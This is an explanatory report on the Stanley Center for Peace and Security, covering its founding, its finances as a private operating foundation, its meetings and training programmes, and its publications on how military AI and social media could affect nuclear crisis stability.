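# The Stanley Center for Peace and Security: AI, nuclear risk and multilateral governance

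## What the Stanley Center is and how it uses its money

The Stanley Center for Peace and Security is a private operating foundation in Muscatine, Iowa. C. Maxwell Stanley, an engineer and businessman, and his wife Elizabeth founded it in 1956 as the Stanley Foundation. Its three issue areas are climate change, nuclear weapons, and mass violence and atrocities. It works on them mainly by bringing officials and experts together, commissioning research and supporting journalists. Its work on AI is part of the nuclear weapons programme and mostly concerns how military uses of AI could make nuclear war more or less likely.

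### The founders and their town

Max Stanley (1904–1984) earned two engineering degrees at the State University of Iowa, married Elizabeth Holthues in 1927 and moved with her to Muscatine in 1932, according to *Stanley, Claude Maxwell* in The Biographical Dictionary of Iowa. At the time, he co-owned a two-man consulting firm. The firm grew to 70 people by 1939 and later to about 700, with clients in more than 30 foreign countries, according to the University of Iowa's *Maxwell C. Stanley*. He also co-founded an office furniture maker, now HNI Corporation, whose shares helped fund the foundation.

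Stanley's interest in peace came out of world federalism, the movement to give a world authority the power to make laws that bind states. He was a leader of the United World Federalists, an American organisation that wanted a much stronger United Nations. InfluenceWatch's *Stanley Center for Peace and Security*, relying on a video from the Center itself, says he thought the world was not ready for federalist reforms and created the foundation to work on particular global problems in the meantime. The Center's president, Keith Porter, gave Radio Iowa a milder account in 2019, saying the founders believed that no single country could fix problems on the scale of nuclear weapons or climate change.

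The first board included three of the couple's children. One of them, Jane Stephenson, died in April 2026 at 89, and the Stanley Center (2026) mourned her as its last link to the founding board.

The family chose Muscatine deliberately. It was home to both of Max Stanley's companies, and the Stanley Center's *Local Commitment* page presents the location as a useful vantage point and a way to continue the family's ties to the town. Wall's *Max*, a review of Ros Jensen's 1990 biography of the same name, likewise describes the small town as a stage Stanley had picked for himself. Almost none of the diplomats and others in the Center's policy audience are nearby, so the Center has to travel to them or pay for them to travel.

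### What a private operating foundation is

US tax law generally treats a charity as a private foundation when its money comes from one family or company rather than the wider public. Most private foundations invest an endowment and must pay out roughly 5 per cent of its value each year, mainly as grants to other charities. A private operating foundation spends mainly on programmes run by its own staff. It is exempt from the ordinary payout rule if it spends directly on those programmes at least 85 per cent of its adjusted net income (broadly, dividends, interest and short-term gains) or of the 5 per cent figure, whichever is smaller. An operating foundation funded by an endowment usually also meets a second test by spending two-thirds of the 5 per cent figure directly on its programmes.

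Siviq's *The Stanley Foundation DBA* reproduces the foundation's 2014 tax return field by field. Five per cent of the endowment came to $5.3 million that year, so a grantmaking foundation of the same size would have had to distribute about $5.0 million after tax. As an operating foundation, the Stanley Foundation needed to spend $2.6 million to pass the income test and $3.5 million to pass the endowment test. It spent $4.0 million on charitable purposes, which was enough to pass both tests but about $1 million less than a grantmaking foundation would have had to distribute.

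The foundation invests the money it does not spend. Its assets rose from $52.5 million in 2011 to $134.5 million at the end of 2024, a year in which it took in $10.7 million and spent $8.4 million. Rising share prices presumably account for most of the growth. The asset totals are book values, which for most of the investments means the price the foundation paid. In 2014 the assets had a market value of $111.4 million and a book value of $81.9 million, so the endowment today is probably worth well over the reported total. Land, buildings and equipment made up $10.7 million of the assets in 2022, after the Center had bought Muscatine's former public library for a new headquarters.

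Some of the endowment comes from shares in HNI, the founders' business. In 2014 the foundation sold donated HNI shares with a recorded cost of $188,000 for $6.7 million. It held another $10.1 million worth at the end of the year.

### Independence, and who holds the Center to account

The Stanley Center raises hardly any money from outside funders. ProPublica's *The Stanley Foundation*, a compilation of its tax data, lists $200 in contributions in 2023, out of total revenue of $23.8 million. From 2011 to 2023, the Center received substantial gifts in only two years, $125,000 in 2011 and $547,547 in 2018. Contributions in the other eleven years totaled less than $8,000. Many think tanks that do similar work have to raise their budgets from governments, companies and other foundations, so their staff write proposals, work to the terms of each grant and report back to the funder.

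In its statement of core values, the Stanley Center attributes its "agility and long-term, independent perspective" to being an endowed, private operating foundation. Its *Our Approach* page adds that it can change course when strategy calls for it, and it has done so. In 2008 it described its programmes as falling into four strategic areas, and it made climate change a core issue only in 2014. It also does not need a donor's permission to decide how to invest, and in 2021 it pledged to sell its holdings in oil, gas and coal.

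The drawback of this freedom is that few outsiders can hold the Center to account. It must file a public tax return every year and obey the federal rules against self-dealing, and state authorities supervise it as they do other charities, but no regulator judges whether a meeting on nuclear risk was worth holding. That is left to the board, where the family remains prominent. The Center's core values include a commitment to "sustained family governance involvement". Its filing for 2023 lists 18 unpaid directors and members, five of them named Stanley, including the chair, Lynne Stanley, a granddaughter of the founders. Jane Stephenson and her daughter were also among the 18. Unlike a think tank, the Center doesn't have to persuade a funder every few years that its work is useful. It can therefore stay with an unfashionable subject for a decade, but its results face no comparable outside test.

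### Whether "grantmaking" is the right word

Databases of American charities list the Center under "Private Grantmaking Foundations". The organisation has long resisted that description. Drake University's *Stanley Foundation*, an older directory entry, says the foundation "does not give grants" but runs its own programmes or works with partners. SourceWatch's *Stanley Foundation* quotes a similar line from the foundation's website in about 2008.

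The Stanley Foundation renamed itself the Stanley Center for Peace and Security in 2019 because people kept misunderstanding what it did. Porter told WVIK, a public radio station in the region, that the word "foundation" had led people to think the organisation only gave out grants. "But the truth is that's not what we do," he said. Tax records still use "Stanley Foundation" because it remains the legal name.

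The returns mostly support Porter, although the flat claim that the Center makes no grants is now out of date. The foundation paid none in 2014. For later years, Granted AI gives the sums and Grantable's *The Stanley Foundation dba* the number of grants:

| Year | Total spending | Grants paid | Number of grants | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4,732,746 | $0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2020 | $4,443,024 | $19,850 | 7 | 0.4% |
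| 2021 | $5,224,735 | $45,000 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 2022 | $6,754,710 | $79,087 | 27 | 1.2% |
| 2023 | $7,833,690 | $119,211 | 22 | 1.5% |

Over the four years from 2020 to 2023 this adds up to 66 grants worth $263,148, or about 1.1 per cent of spending. (Granted AI's own totals of 93 grants and $342,000 are too high, because they count 2022 twice.)

Very little of this money went to policy work. The largest grant, $50,000 in 2022 to the advocacy group Women of Color Advancing Peace and Security, was well over half of that year's giving. In 2023 no recipient worked on nuclear weapons or AI, and most were in Iowa. Muscatine's community college foundation, its museum of pearl buttons and the Meskwaki Settlement School received $10,000 each. The center also gave a few hundred dollars to a dachshund rescue in Florida and $200 to the local YMCA, amounts that look more like matched personal donations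 than a funding strategy.

The Center does pay outsiders in other ways, and these are easy to confuse with grants. It may cover a diplomat's flight to a meeting, pay an author for a commissioned paper, support a journalist through a reporting fellowship, or split the cost of an event with a partner. In each case the money buys a piece of the Center's own programme, whereas a grant supports work that belongs to the recipient. The return for 2022, which Intellispect sets out by type of expense, keeps some of these costs apart:

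- Salaries, pensions and benefits came to $2.9 million, or 43 per cent of all spending.
- Travel, conferences and meetings cost $498,378, more than six times the amount paid in grants.
- Printing and publications cost only $14,017.
- "Other expenses" came to $1.46 million.

These lines and the smaller ones for taxes, premises and depreciation add up to about $1.2 million less than the total. The difference should be legal, accounting and other professional fees, which have their own lines on the tax form. Fees for commissioned papers are probably included there or under "other expenses", but neither figure measures research spending. Professional fees also include the cost of managing the endowment, which made up nearly all of the "other professional fees" in 2014. Spending on reporting fellowships is just as hard to trace, because all 22 grants in 2023 went to organisations, so any payments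 to individual journalists must appear elsewhere in the accounts.

The family does have a conventional grantmaker, the Holthues Trust, which shares the Center's address and telephone number. Siviq's *Holthues Trust* describes it as a separate private foundation, apparently named after Elizabeth Stanley's family, with two of the Center's employees as treasurer and secretary and several of the Center's directors on its board. The Trust paid $2,068,000 in grants in 2024, about 17 times what the Center gave away in 2023. The Trust does not seem to fund the Center, which received only $200 in contributions in 2023, when the Trust spent almost $2 million.

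The Center may commission a paper from a researcher or small organisation working on AI and nuclear weapons, invite them to a meeting, or run one with them, but it is unlikely to give them a grant.

### Three issue areas and a small staff

The Center says it wants to help limit global warming to 1.5°C. It favours early, structural measures to prevent mass violence and atrocities that target people because of their identity, and it promotes "risk reduction solutions" to help states prevent the use of nuclear weapons. It also runs a journalism programme and a global education programme for teachers and students around Muscatine.

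The nuclear aim, as worded, is narrower than a call for disarmament, and it rests on a few ideas that recur throughout the Center's work on AI. Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It depends on rivals believing that the threat is real and that the ability to carry it out would survive a first strike. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Nuclear risk reduction covers measures that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals, such as hotlines between capitals and advance notice of missile tests.

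Risk reduction is appealing when arms control is in trouble, because governments can still negotiate a hotline or a notification agreement when they can't agree on a treaty to reduce warheads. Porter told Radio Iowa in 2019 that the number of nuclear weapons had fallen drastically during his time at the foundation, but that governments were now abandoning the treaties behind those cuts.

The Stanley Center's website lists 26 staff members, though its page about the center's rating as an employer says there are 27. The center had 24 in 2019, so its staff has barely grown, although annual spending rose by almost half between 2019 and 2024. Most of the staff work in management, communications and operations. Each of the three issue areas has two programme officers of its own.

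The nuclear weapons staff are Ben Loehrke, a senior programme officer who has appeared in the foundation's tax filings since 2017, and Luisa Kenausis, an associate programme officer, whose post Scoville Fellowship's *Our Team* also lists. Nobody on the staff list has AI in their title. The public accounts are no more specific. The programme entry in Granted AI's profile lists $4.3 million beside a general statement about a secure peace, and gives no separate figure for nuclear weapons or AI. Two people covering the whole nuclear field cannot produce much AI research by themselves, so the Center depends heavily on outside authors and partner organisations for its AI work.

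## How its meetings, partnerships and training work

The Stanley Center does much of its work through meetings, often closed, where it brings officials and experts together to discuss a policy question. It also uses these meetings to train people early in their careers.

### From a question to a written brief

A convening starts with a question, often one that governments will soon have to deal with. In October 2011 the Stanley Center asked a group of experts and policymakers how summits could help keep nuclear materials secure, five months before national leaders met in Seoul to discuss the same subject. Before a two-day Policy Lab on nuclear security in 2016, it had the facilitator, Elizabeth Turpen, interview people in the field. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Insights from the Stanley Foundation's Policy Lab on Nuclear Security* describes the aim as finding out where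 the nuclear policy community could still make progress.

The Center often works with a partner, which adds contacts and expertise its small staff lacks. The Center supplied the organiser for the nuclear roundtable at its *55th Strategy for Peace Conference* (2014), while the chair, Matthew Bunn, and the rapporteur, who writes up the discussion, came from a Harvard research project on nuclear weapons and energy. The Center's *Making Just Transition Happen* (2025) reports on a meeting with Climate Action Network International, a coalition of environmental groups, about how to protect workers and communities during the shift away from fossil fuels. The two organisations wanted to influence that year's UN climate conference in Brazil.

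Participants usually come by invitation, and their remarks are kept confidential. The Stanley Foundation's *Nuclear Weapons, Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2006) records a six-day conference at a resort in Sedona, Arizona, where the UN's head of disarmament affairs and several ambassadors took part in informal, off-the-record discussions. Speaking off the record lets ambassadors try out ideas their governments haven't approved without the press reporting them.

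Afterwards the rapporteur and organisers write a brief. The Stanley Foundation's *A Multistakeholder Governance Agenda* (2016) carries the standard warning that participants "neither reviewed nor approved" the text and may not agree with all of it. This protects the participants, but it fits poorly with the purpose of the meetings. According to the announcement of the Stanley Center's *57th Strategy for Peace Conference* (2016), where that roundtable took place, each group was meant to reach consensus recommendations. Readers of the brief therefore get a consensus that the participants have not approved. Similarly, a nuclear brief that the Stanley Center published in 2008 reports that a majority of participants thought smaller US nuclear forces would help arms control, but the participants did not get to check this account of their views.

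Negotiators in formal talks speak on instructions from their governments and argue over a text that those governments will have to abide by. Officials at a convening can speak for themselves and don't have to agree to anything. Diplomats often call such unofficial talks track two diplomacy. These talks can continue when official ones have broken down, but they can't produce a hotline or a treaty on their own.

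A meeting brief records what a selected group of people thought over a few days, and a different group might have reached different findings. The Center commissions research separately, and sometimes circulates papers before a meeting so that participants start with the same background.

### Policy conferences since 1960

The Stanley Center has held policy conferences for almost as long as it has existed. A catalogue record for the Swarthmore College Peace Collection dates them to 1960. TriCollege Libraries' *Box 3*, an archive list, gives the early ones the title "Conference to Plan a Strategy for Peace", which later became the Strategy for Peace Conference. The numbering fits one conference a year, with the 28th held in 1987 and the 57th in 2016. The 28th produced the Stanley Foundation's *Indochina options* (1987).

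Those two conferences and the ones in 2011 and 2014 met in Warrenton, Virginia, about an hour's drive from Washington and within easy reach of American officials. By then the conference consisted of several "autonomous" roundtables that met at the same time, each with its own subject, chair and rapporteur. There were three in 2014, on climate change, mass atrocities and nuclear security, and a fourth in 2016 on global governance. The Sedona meeting was the 41st in a separate series on the future of the United Nations.

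The conference changed considerably after its sixtieth edition. According to the Stanley Center's *Disrupting the History of Racism in Peace and Security*, the 61st was a series of events in early 2022 on racism in the Center's three policy fields. The Center worked with Women of Color Advancing Peace and Security, the advocacy group to which it also gave a grant that year. The nuclear event, on racism and the origins of the atomic bomb, brought together historians, sociologists, journalists, students and nuclear experts. The Center said it had helped to perpetuate systemic racism. The participants were more varied than the usual officials and policy experts, but the subject was less closely tied to any imminent government decision.

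### The Accelerator Initiative

The Accelerator Initiative gives women and nonbinary people early in their careers a place at the Center's nuclear policy meetings. The Center started it in 2019 after joining Gender Champions in Nuclear Policy, a network of organisations that make commitments on gender equality. The Stanley Center's *Accelerator Initiative* page sets out the terms. Applicants must:

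- be women or nonbinary people who work, or want to work, in risk reduction, nuclear policy or a related field;
- be in the first ten years of their career;
- hold at least a bachelor's degree.

The Center also looks for some previous work or study in nuclear policy, and tries to choose people with different backgrounds and specialisms. Participants can attend its nuclear events for two calendar years, with travel and accommodation provided. They don't have to attend every event, but the Center expects them to go to as many as they can.

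There have been six cohorts of three to five people, 25 in all. The Center announced the second in early 2020 and extended it until 2022 because the pandemic prevented most of its in-person events. Applications for the next cohort open in early 2027.

The programme's subject has changed. Members of the 2019 cohort each wrote a paper on nuclear weapons and emerging technology, on topics from cyber capabilities to satellite monitoring of uranium production. The 2026–2027 programme focuses on nuclear risk reduction, and its selection criteria do not mention AI or technology. Some recent participants have nonetheless worked on AI. Francesca Azzia, in the fifth cohort, worked in NATO's data and AI policy unit before moving to its nuclear policy directorate, and Isabel Martinez, in the same cohort, worked on responsible military use of AI at the US State Department.

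Kenausis (2020) interviewed the first cohort for *Next Gen on Nukes and Tech*, the fullest account of what participants get out of the meetings. Jen Spindel, then an assistant professor at the University of Oklahoma, described an event on using distributed ledgers for nuclear safeguards. A distributed ledger is a record that many parties hold copies of, so that none can easily alter it unnoticed. Safeguards are the checks that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. Spindel arrived thinking bitcoin, the example she knew, was "kind of pointless". She left with a basic grasp of the technology and an interest in how states misjudge each other's cyber capabilities, which became the subject of her paper.

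Spindel also attended a session on the militarisation of AI and was pleased that the technical experts there took seriously questions about the social and political effects of new technology. Grace Liu, who was developing machine learning tools to monitor satellite images of weapons sites, had a one-on-one breakfast with a senior figure in the field before one of the AI events. She called it one of the most useful mentoring experiences she had ever had.

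These accounts are specific enough to be believable, but the participants had little reason to complain. They were early-career researchers in a small field, and their interviewer, Luisa Kenausis, was the staff member who coordinated the programme. The Center also edited the interviews for length and clarity and published them in its own magazine. The accounts describe what the participants learned and do not mention any effect on the officials and technical experts in the room.

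### Training in open-source analysis

The Center's training most closely related to technology is in open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information such as commercial satellite images. Researchers outside government can now find missile sites and estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made, but they can also make mistakes or put people at risk by publishing what they find.

In July 2019 the Center held a workshop in Boulder, Colorado, with the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental programme that uses public data to reduce nuclear risk. Leading analysts discussed ethical problems, such as when a satellite image might endanger bystanders. Chantell Murphy, another member of the first Accelerator cohort, told Kenausis she was grateful to have joined the Center's discussions on ethics in open-source analysis at an early stage. The Stanley Center (2022) refers to a series of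 workshops and reports on the subject. *The rise of open source intelligence*, an academic article, cites one of the reports, *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*.

The work on ethics then became teaching material. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that tracks the world's nuclear arsenals, ran a week-long bootcamp in Washington for more than two dozen new analysts. The federation's *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* says Stanley Center staff introduced ethical frameworks on the first day, and that the theme continued through the week. A second bootcamp, in Montreal, drew participants from about a dozen countries, including China. They finished by assessing a North Korean missile test and calculating a reactor's plutonium output, according to the federation's *Reflections from the 2026 FAS Nuclear Analysis Bootcamp* (2026). The organisers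 put only first names on the name tags so that job titles wouldn't discourage anyone from asking basic questions.

The Center has also run an event of its own, Open Source Intelligence IRL. According to its *Nuclear Weapons* page, participants chose analytical problems about nuclear weapons, designed the research and tried to solve the problems together.

### Oral history and journalism

The oral history project is more about people who have worked on nuclear risk reduction than about technology. The Stanley Center's *Adventures in Nuclear Risk Reduction* already publishes first-person stories by such people. The project adds recorded interviews, and the Center is working on it with a think tank, the British American Security Information Council (BASIC).

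The Center's oral history project with BASIC began with a workshop in Istanbul in November 2025. An oral historian from the University of California, Berkeley, taught nineteen early and mid-career researchers how to design an interview, handle sensitive information and deal with conflicting memories (Fargnoli, *BASIC and Stanley Center Host Oral History Training Workshop*). A retired US official with 38 years in arms control and related work told them about negotiations. Each participant was then to interview someone who had worked on risk reduction, and the partners planned to publish the recordings alongside a conference in 2026. In March 2026 the Center also hosted an invitation-only dinner in Washington for others with similar projects (Stanley Center, *Salon Dinner on Oral History and Risk Reduction*, 2026).

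In an oral history, unlike a closed meeting, the speaker is named and the public can read the result. Martini, a participant, notes in *Oral History as a Strategic Tool for Nuclear Risk Reduction* that speakers review and authorise the text before publication. This may make former officials more willing to talk, but it also lets them remove anything embarrassing.

The journalism programme covers all three of the Center's issue areas, not only nuclear weapons. It runs seven to ten workshops, reporting fellowships and other projects a year, according to the Center's profile at the Global Forum for Media Development, an association of media organisations. In October 2025, for example, the Center co-hosted a 90-minute session on using open-source nuclear analysis in reporting, as the Open Nuclear Network's *ONN at the 2025 International Press Institute World Congress* (2025) describes. One of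 the presenters, Elin Bergner, was a former Accelerator who had attended the Washington bootcamp that July. The programmes draw on one another's participants, but this also means that some of the same people benefit several times.

### Does convening work?

The case for convening holds only if contact between people who seldom meet improves their understanding, this better understanding leads to ideas governments could use, and those ideas reach people who can act on them.

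There is reasonable evidence that contact improves understanding, at least among the people who come. Spindel changed her mind about a technology, and Martini credits long days and shared meals in Istanbul with building trust among people from four continents. But participants select themselves. Accelerators apply because they already care about nuclear policy, and an official who thinks risk reduction is naive can decline an invitation. The Center also chooses whom to invite.

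The Stanley Center would reply that it deliberately seeks out marginalised views and never sets an agenda unilaterally. Paying for travel helps only people who want to come but otherwise couldn't. In a 2016 brief on a roundtable, the Center openly discussed the power of whoever organises a meeting. Participants in the roundtable thought a neutral convener worked best when the parties were competing over the outcome, and a committed one when they already shared a goal. The Center is somewhere in between, since it wants to help people find common ground but has already decided that nuclear risks should be reduced.

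Meetings vary a lot in whether the understanding they build leads to usable ideas. The ethics workshops produced something that analysts now learn in training. The 2016 roundtable on global governance mainly recommended more study, in the form of a taxonomy of coalitions and a series of case studies, which gives officials little to act on. Political events can also overtake a sensible question. Bunn's group met in October 2014 to discuss, among other things, how to shield nuclear security cooperation with Russia from political disputes. Two months later, Russia told the United States that it was ending most of their joint work.

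The hardest thing for the Stanley Center to show is that its ideas reach decision-makers. It tries to bring those people to its meetings, and has often succeeded. An adviser in the UN Secretary-General's office, for instance, chaired its 2014 climate roundtable. The Center also argues that real progress needs action by many parties, which is a good reason to bring them together. But attendance doesn't show that a meeting influenced anyone. An official who picks up an idea at an off-the-record meeting has no reason to say where it came from, and may not remember. The confidentiality that makes the meetings useful also hides most of the evidence of whether they worked.

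No independent evaluation of the Center's meetings or training appears to be public. The "external assessment" the Center commissioned for the 2016 Policy Lab covered the nuclear policy field, not the Center's own work. The favourable reviews of the bootcamps and the Istanbul workshop all appeared on the websites of the organisations that ran them.

The Center could test some of this fairly easily by asking participants a year later what they had done differently, without revealing what anyone said. It could also compare the careers of the people it chose for the Accelerator Initiative with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. Without that comparison, an Accelerator's later appointment to a senior government post is weak evidence that the programme works, because several Accelerators were already working for governments or NATO when they joined.

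## What it has published on AI and nuclear risk

In their *Introduction* to a roundtable of linked essays in the Texas National Security Review, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) define strategic stability roughly as a condition in which nuclear rivals deter each other and neither has a rational reason to strike first or escalate.

The condition holds only while each side can still retaliate after a first strike, and while leaders have enough time, and a reliable enough command system, to tell a real attack from a false alarm. They also need a roughly accurate picture of what the other side is doing and why.

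AI could undermine all of this. It could sort through data from satellites and other sensors to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles. Inside NC3, it could leave leaders less time to decide or give them bad advice that they trust too much. It could also spread false information among leaders and the public during a crisis.

The Stanley Center's publications cover these dangers unevenly. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2019), a discussion paper for the Center, focuses on military decisions. *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), edited by Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke, is a book about social media and nuclear crises that the Center helped produce. The book includes only a few sentences on the search for hidden nuclear forces, and Scharre's paper does not discuss it.

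### Making nuclear forces easier to find

Submarines and mobile launchers survive an attack because, unlike missile silos, they are hard to locate, so a state that has them can wait before retaliating. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020) warn in *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information Ecosystem*, the book's closing chapter, that AI combined with sensors everywhere could increasingly make these forces easier to find. They add that states with small arsenals might fear being disarmed, by cyberattack for example, and respond with plans to fire first or to retaliate automatically if their leaders are cut off.

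The chapter contains no estimate of how well such tracking works or when it might become good enough to act on, and it doesn't cover how the tracked state could respond. Trinkunas and Lin discuss countermeasures in 2026. A state could feed false signals to enemy sensors or corrupt the data used to train enemy AI, much as protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 dazzled surveillance cameras with lasers. The defender has the easier task. An attacker must find nearly every launcher, because a few survivors could destroy the attacker's cities, so the defender only has to make the attacker doubt that it has found them all.

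Other responses would make matters worse. A state that feared for its forces might adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before incoming warheads land, or let field commanders decide when to use nuclear weapons. It could do either because it believed its submarines were exposed, even if they were not.

### Military AI and nuclear decisions

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote his paper in July 2019 for a workshop on the militarisation of AI. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, which armed forces will use in everything from logistics to personnel. He therefore considers military use of AI no more alarming in itself than military use of computers, but he names lethal autonomous weapons and nuclear operations as uses that could be harmful.

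Scharre prefers to compare AI to the industrial revolutions, which changed war through many ordinary technologies rather than one special weapon. Governments were unprepared for the change, and tens of millions of people died in two world wars.

Most of the dangers he describes come from AI's brittleness. A system may perform very well in the conditions it was trained for and fail suddenly in slightly different ones. Waymo, a self-driving car company, had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads to find such failures. Armed forces have almost no data from real wars to test against, so a system could pass every exercise and still cause an accident in its first battle.

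AI could also cause a disaster by following its instructions exactly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviet Union shot down a US reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When it did, they changed their minds. An autonomous system programmed with the earlier decision would have attacked.

Scharre doubts that keeping a person in charge solves the problem, because people tend to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, which is known as automation bias. Human supervisors of the US Patriot air defence system failed to stop two friendly-fire incidents in 2003. In one experiment, participants followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building even after being told it was broken.

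Competition adds to these risks because countries may remove people from decisions in order to act faster than their rivals, or field systems before testing them properly. As a warning, Scharre cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty algorithm. War has no equivalent of the trading halts that stock exchanges can impose when prices move too fast.

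The passage on nuclear stability is only a paragraph long and centres on a night in 1983 when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was malfunctioning. Scharre fears that a future operator would believe a false alarm from a more complex and opaque system. He also mentions nuclear-armed drones, which could crash with their weapons or be mistaken for a deliberate escalation.

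### How much an alarm should count

An illustrative calculation shows why Petrov's scepticism was reasonable. The figures are invented and do not describe any real warning system. Suppose that:

- the chance of a real attack in a given period is one in a million;
- the system detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks;
- it raises a false alarm in one period out of every 10,000 without an attack.

Over a billion periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 999 of them. In the other 999,999,000 periods it would raise about 100,000 false alarms. The share of real alarms would therefore be 999 ÷ (999 + 100,000), or about 1 per cent. An operator who has heard that the system catches 99.9 per cent of attacks may take an alarm as near proof of an attack, when it is about 99 per cent likely to be false.

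Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 9% |
| An attack has a chance of one in 1,000 | 91% |
| A second, independent system of the same quality also raises an alarm | 99% |

An independent check helps far more than better detection, which makes almost no difference. A human operator is supposed to provide that check, but an operator who accepts the machine's answer out of automation bias adds no information. Two AI systems trained on the same data would have a similar problem, since they could make the same mistake at the same time.

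The table also shows that an alarm deserves more weight when an attack is more likely. So if false rumours from outside the warning system persuade a leader that war is coming, a faulty alarm will look much more convincing.

### Scharre's remedies

Scharre thinks arms control for AI as a whole is infeasible, because the technology is widely available and businesses drive its development. He sees more hope in limits on particular uses and in greater openness between states, though verification would be hard because inspectors can't count software as they count missiles. He also wants countries to build their own circuit breakers into automated systems. He mainly recommends that armed forces test their systems better and keep people in overall control, combining human and machine judgement.

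These are sensible measures for most military AI, but by his own account they are weakest for nuclear weapons. He explains that armed forces cannot fully test a system until there is a war, and that operators tend to defer to machines, but he does not say how they could keep their judgement independent. The paper also leaves out disinformation.

### Social media and nuclear crises

The book *Three Tweets to Midnight* grew out of a conversation at Stanford University in spring 2017, when Donald Trump was threatening North Korea on Twitter. Ben Loehrke, the Center's nuclear programme officer, discussed with Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin whether a tweet could start a nuclear war. They explored the question that October at a roundtable at the Center's 58th Strategy for Peace Conference. A Stanley Foundation brief, also titled *Three Tweets to Midnight*, records the discussion. Loehrke told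 Movroydis, in an interview for the Hoover Institution, that the Center then joined Hoover and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation in commissioning papers. A second workshop brought together forty experts. Hoover's press published the book, but the Stanley Center was a full partner, and Loehrke was one of the three editors.

The book *Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020) opens with a thought experiment in which the Cuban Missile Crisis takes place in an age of social media. Amateur analysts find the Soviet missiles in commercial satellite images and publish them before President Kennedy can announce the discovery. Trolls cast doubt on the pictures, and disgruntled officials leak the military's plan to invade Cuba. Kennedy, who in reality had days to deliberate in private, faces public pressure to act before he has thought the problem through.

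The authors expect this pressure to push leaders towards fast, intuitive thinking when they most need to think slowly and analytically. False information could also reach leaders directly. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a false report about Israel and reminded the Israelis on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. In Britain's 2017 election, moderate Labour officials aimed Facebook advertisements at their own leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and his closest aides to make them think the party was running the campaign they wanted. A foreign government could presumably target leaders in the same way.

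Governments also cannot always control the stories they spread. In another chapter, Jeffrey Lewis describes Russian arms control negotiators who came to believe their own side's false claims about American missile defences. Kelly Greenhill argues that rumours used to show resolve can alarm an opponent into escalating.

The examples show that leaders can be fooled, but none came close to causing nuclear use. The psychological argument is also less settled than the opening chapter suggests. Trinkunas and colleagues say that few academic studies have yet examined whether social media encourages fast thinking, and that people may think more carefully when the stakes are high. Ben O'Loughlin, another contributor, sees too little evidence that political messages persuade people better on social media than in older media.

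AI plays a small part in this, mainly through the algorithms that choose what users see, automated accounts (bots), and fake video and audio, which the authors treat as a future problem. The Hoover Institution's press release described bots as "automated artificial intelligence systems", but some bots are simple scripts that repost messages without using AI.

The book's largest omission is the use of AI within official channels. Its editors assume that information vetted by intelligence agencies is safer than social media, so they propose teams to help leaders assess what they see there. But if those agencies use AI to sift their data, its mistakes may reach leaders as vetted information. Scientific advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) raised a similar concern that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough if AI makes the information that person relies on less trustworthy.

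The editors' best recommendations are to end the need for launch on warning, which leaves an American president less than half an hour to decide, and to require other senior officials to agree before a leader can order a nuclear strike. These changes have little to do with technology and would help whether the pressure came from a tweet, a faulty satellite or an AI system.

### The Accelerators' papers

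Two members of the first Accelerator cohort planned papers that would have extended this work. Sylvia Mishra expected to show that combining emerging technologies with strategic weapons in South Asia could lower the threshold for nuclear use, shorten the time for decisions and set off a chain of competition among China, India and Pakistan. Jen Spindel planned to examine whether states that feared cyberattacks on their NC3 would have more reason to use nuclear weapons.

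Kenausis wrote that the Center would publish the papers in summer 2020, but web searches turn up no published version of either. Mishra's paper would have been especially useful, because Scharre's nuclear examples are all American or Soviet. Spindel's question is still open, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an essay in the 2026 roundtable, examines whether uncertainty about weaknesses in NC3 encourages early nuclear use or makes states more cautious.

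### What has changed since 2020

Trinkunas and Lin organised that roundtable with support from the Stanton Foundation, and they do not credit the Stanley Center with any part in it. The roundtable is indirectly connected to the Center through *Three Tweets to Midnight*. Trinkunas says in the Texas National Security Review's podcast *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* that editing it made him and Lin wonder what other technologies might do to nuclear crises.

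AI has advanced a lot since 2019, when Scharre described systems that could do only the tasks they were built for. Trinkunas and Lin now worry about AI advisers that make things up, and about systems trained on secret data reaching different conclusions from systems trained on public data. Relevant data remains scarce. Scharre pointed out that there have been too few surprise attacks for a machine to learn what precedes one, and there are still very few nuclear crises to learn from. Developers may have to use simulations instead, which could introduce new errors.

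Trinkunas is less worried about automation bias than Scharre was. He says in the podcast that armed forces have been adapting to automation since at least the Second World War, and that people think too little about bad data. However, the Patriot incidents happened after decades of such experience, which is a reason for caution.

Trinkunas and Lin also present the case that AI can help stabilize a crisis. It could help analysts pick out real signals from a mass of data, so that leaders misread each other less often. Earlier and better warning would also give leaders more time to think. Scharre argued in 2019 that if AI could reliably detect preparations for a surprise attack, states might decide against attempting one. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees possible gains in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, provided people still make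 the critical decisions. Experts at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw both risks in using AI in NC3 and areas where it might be useful.

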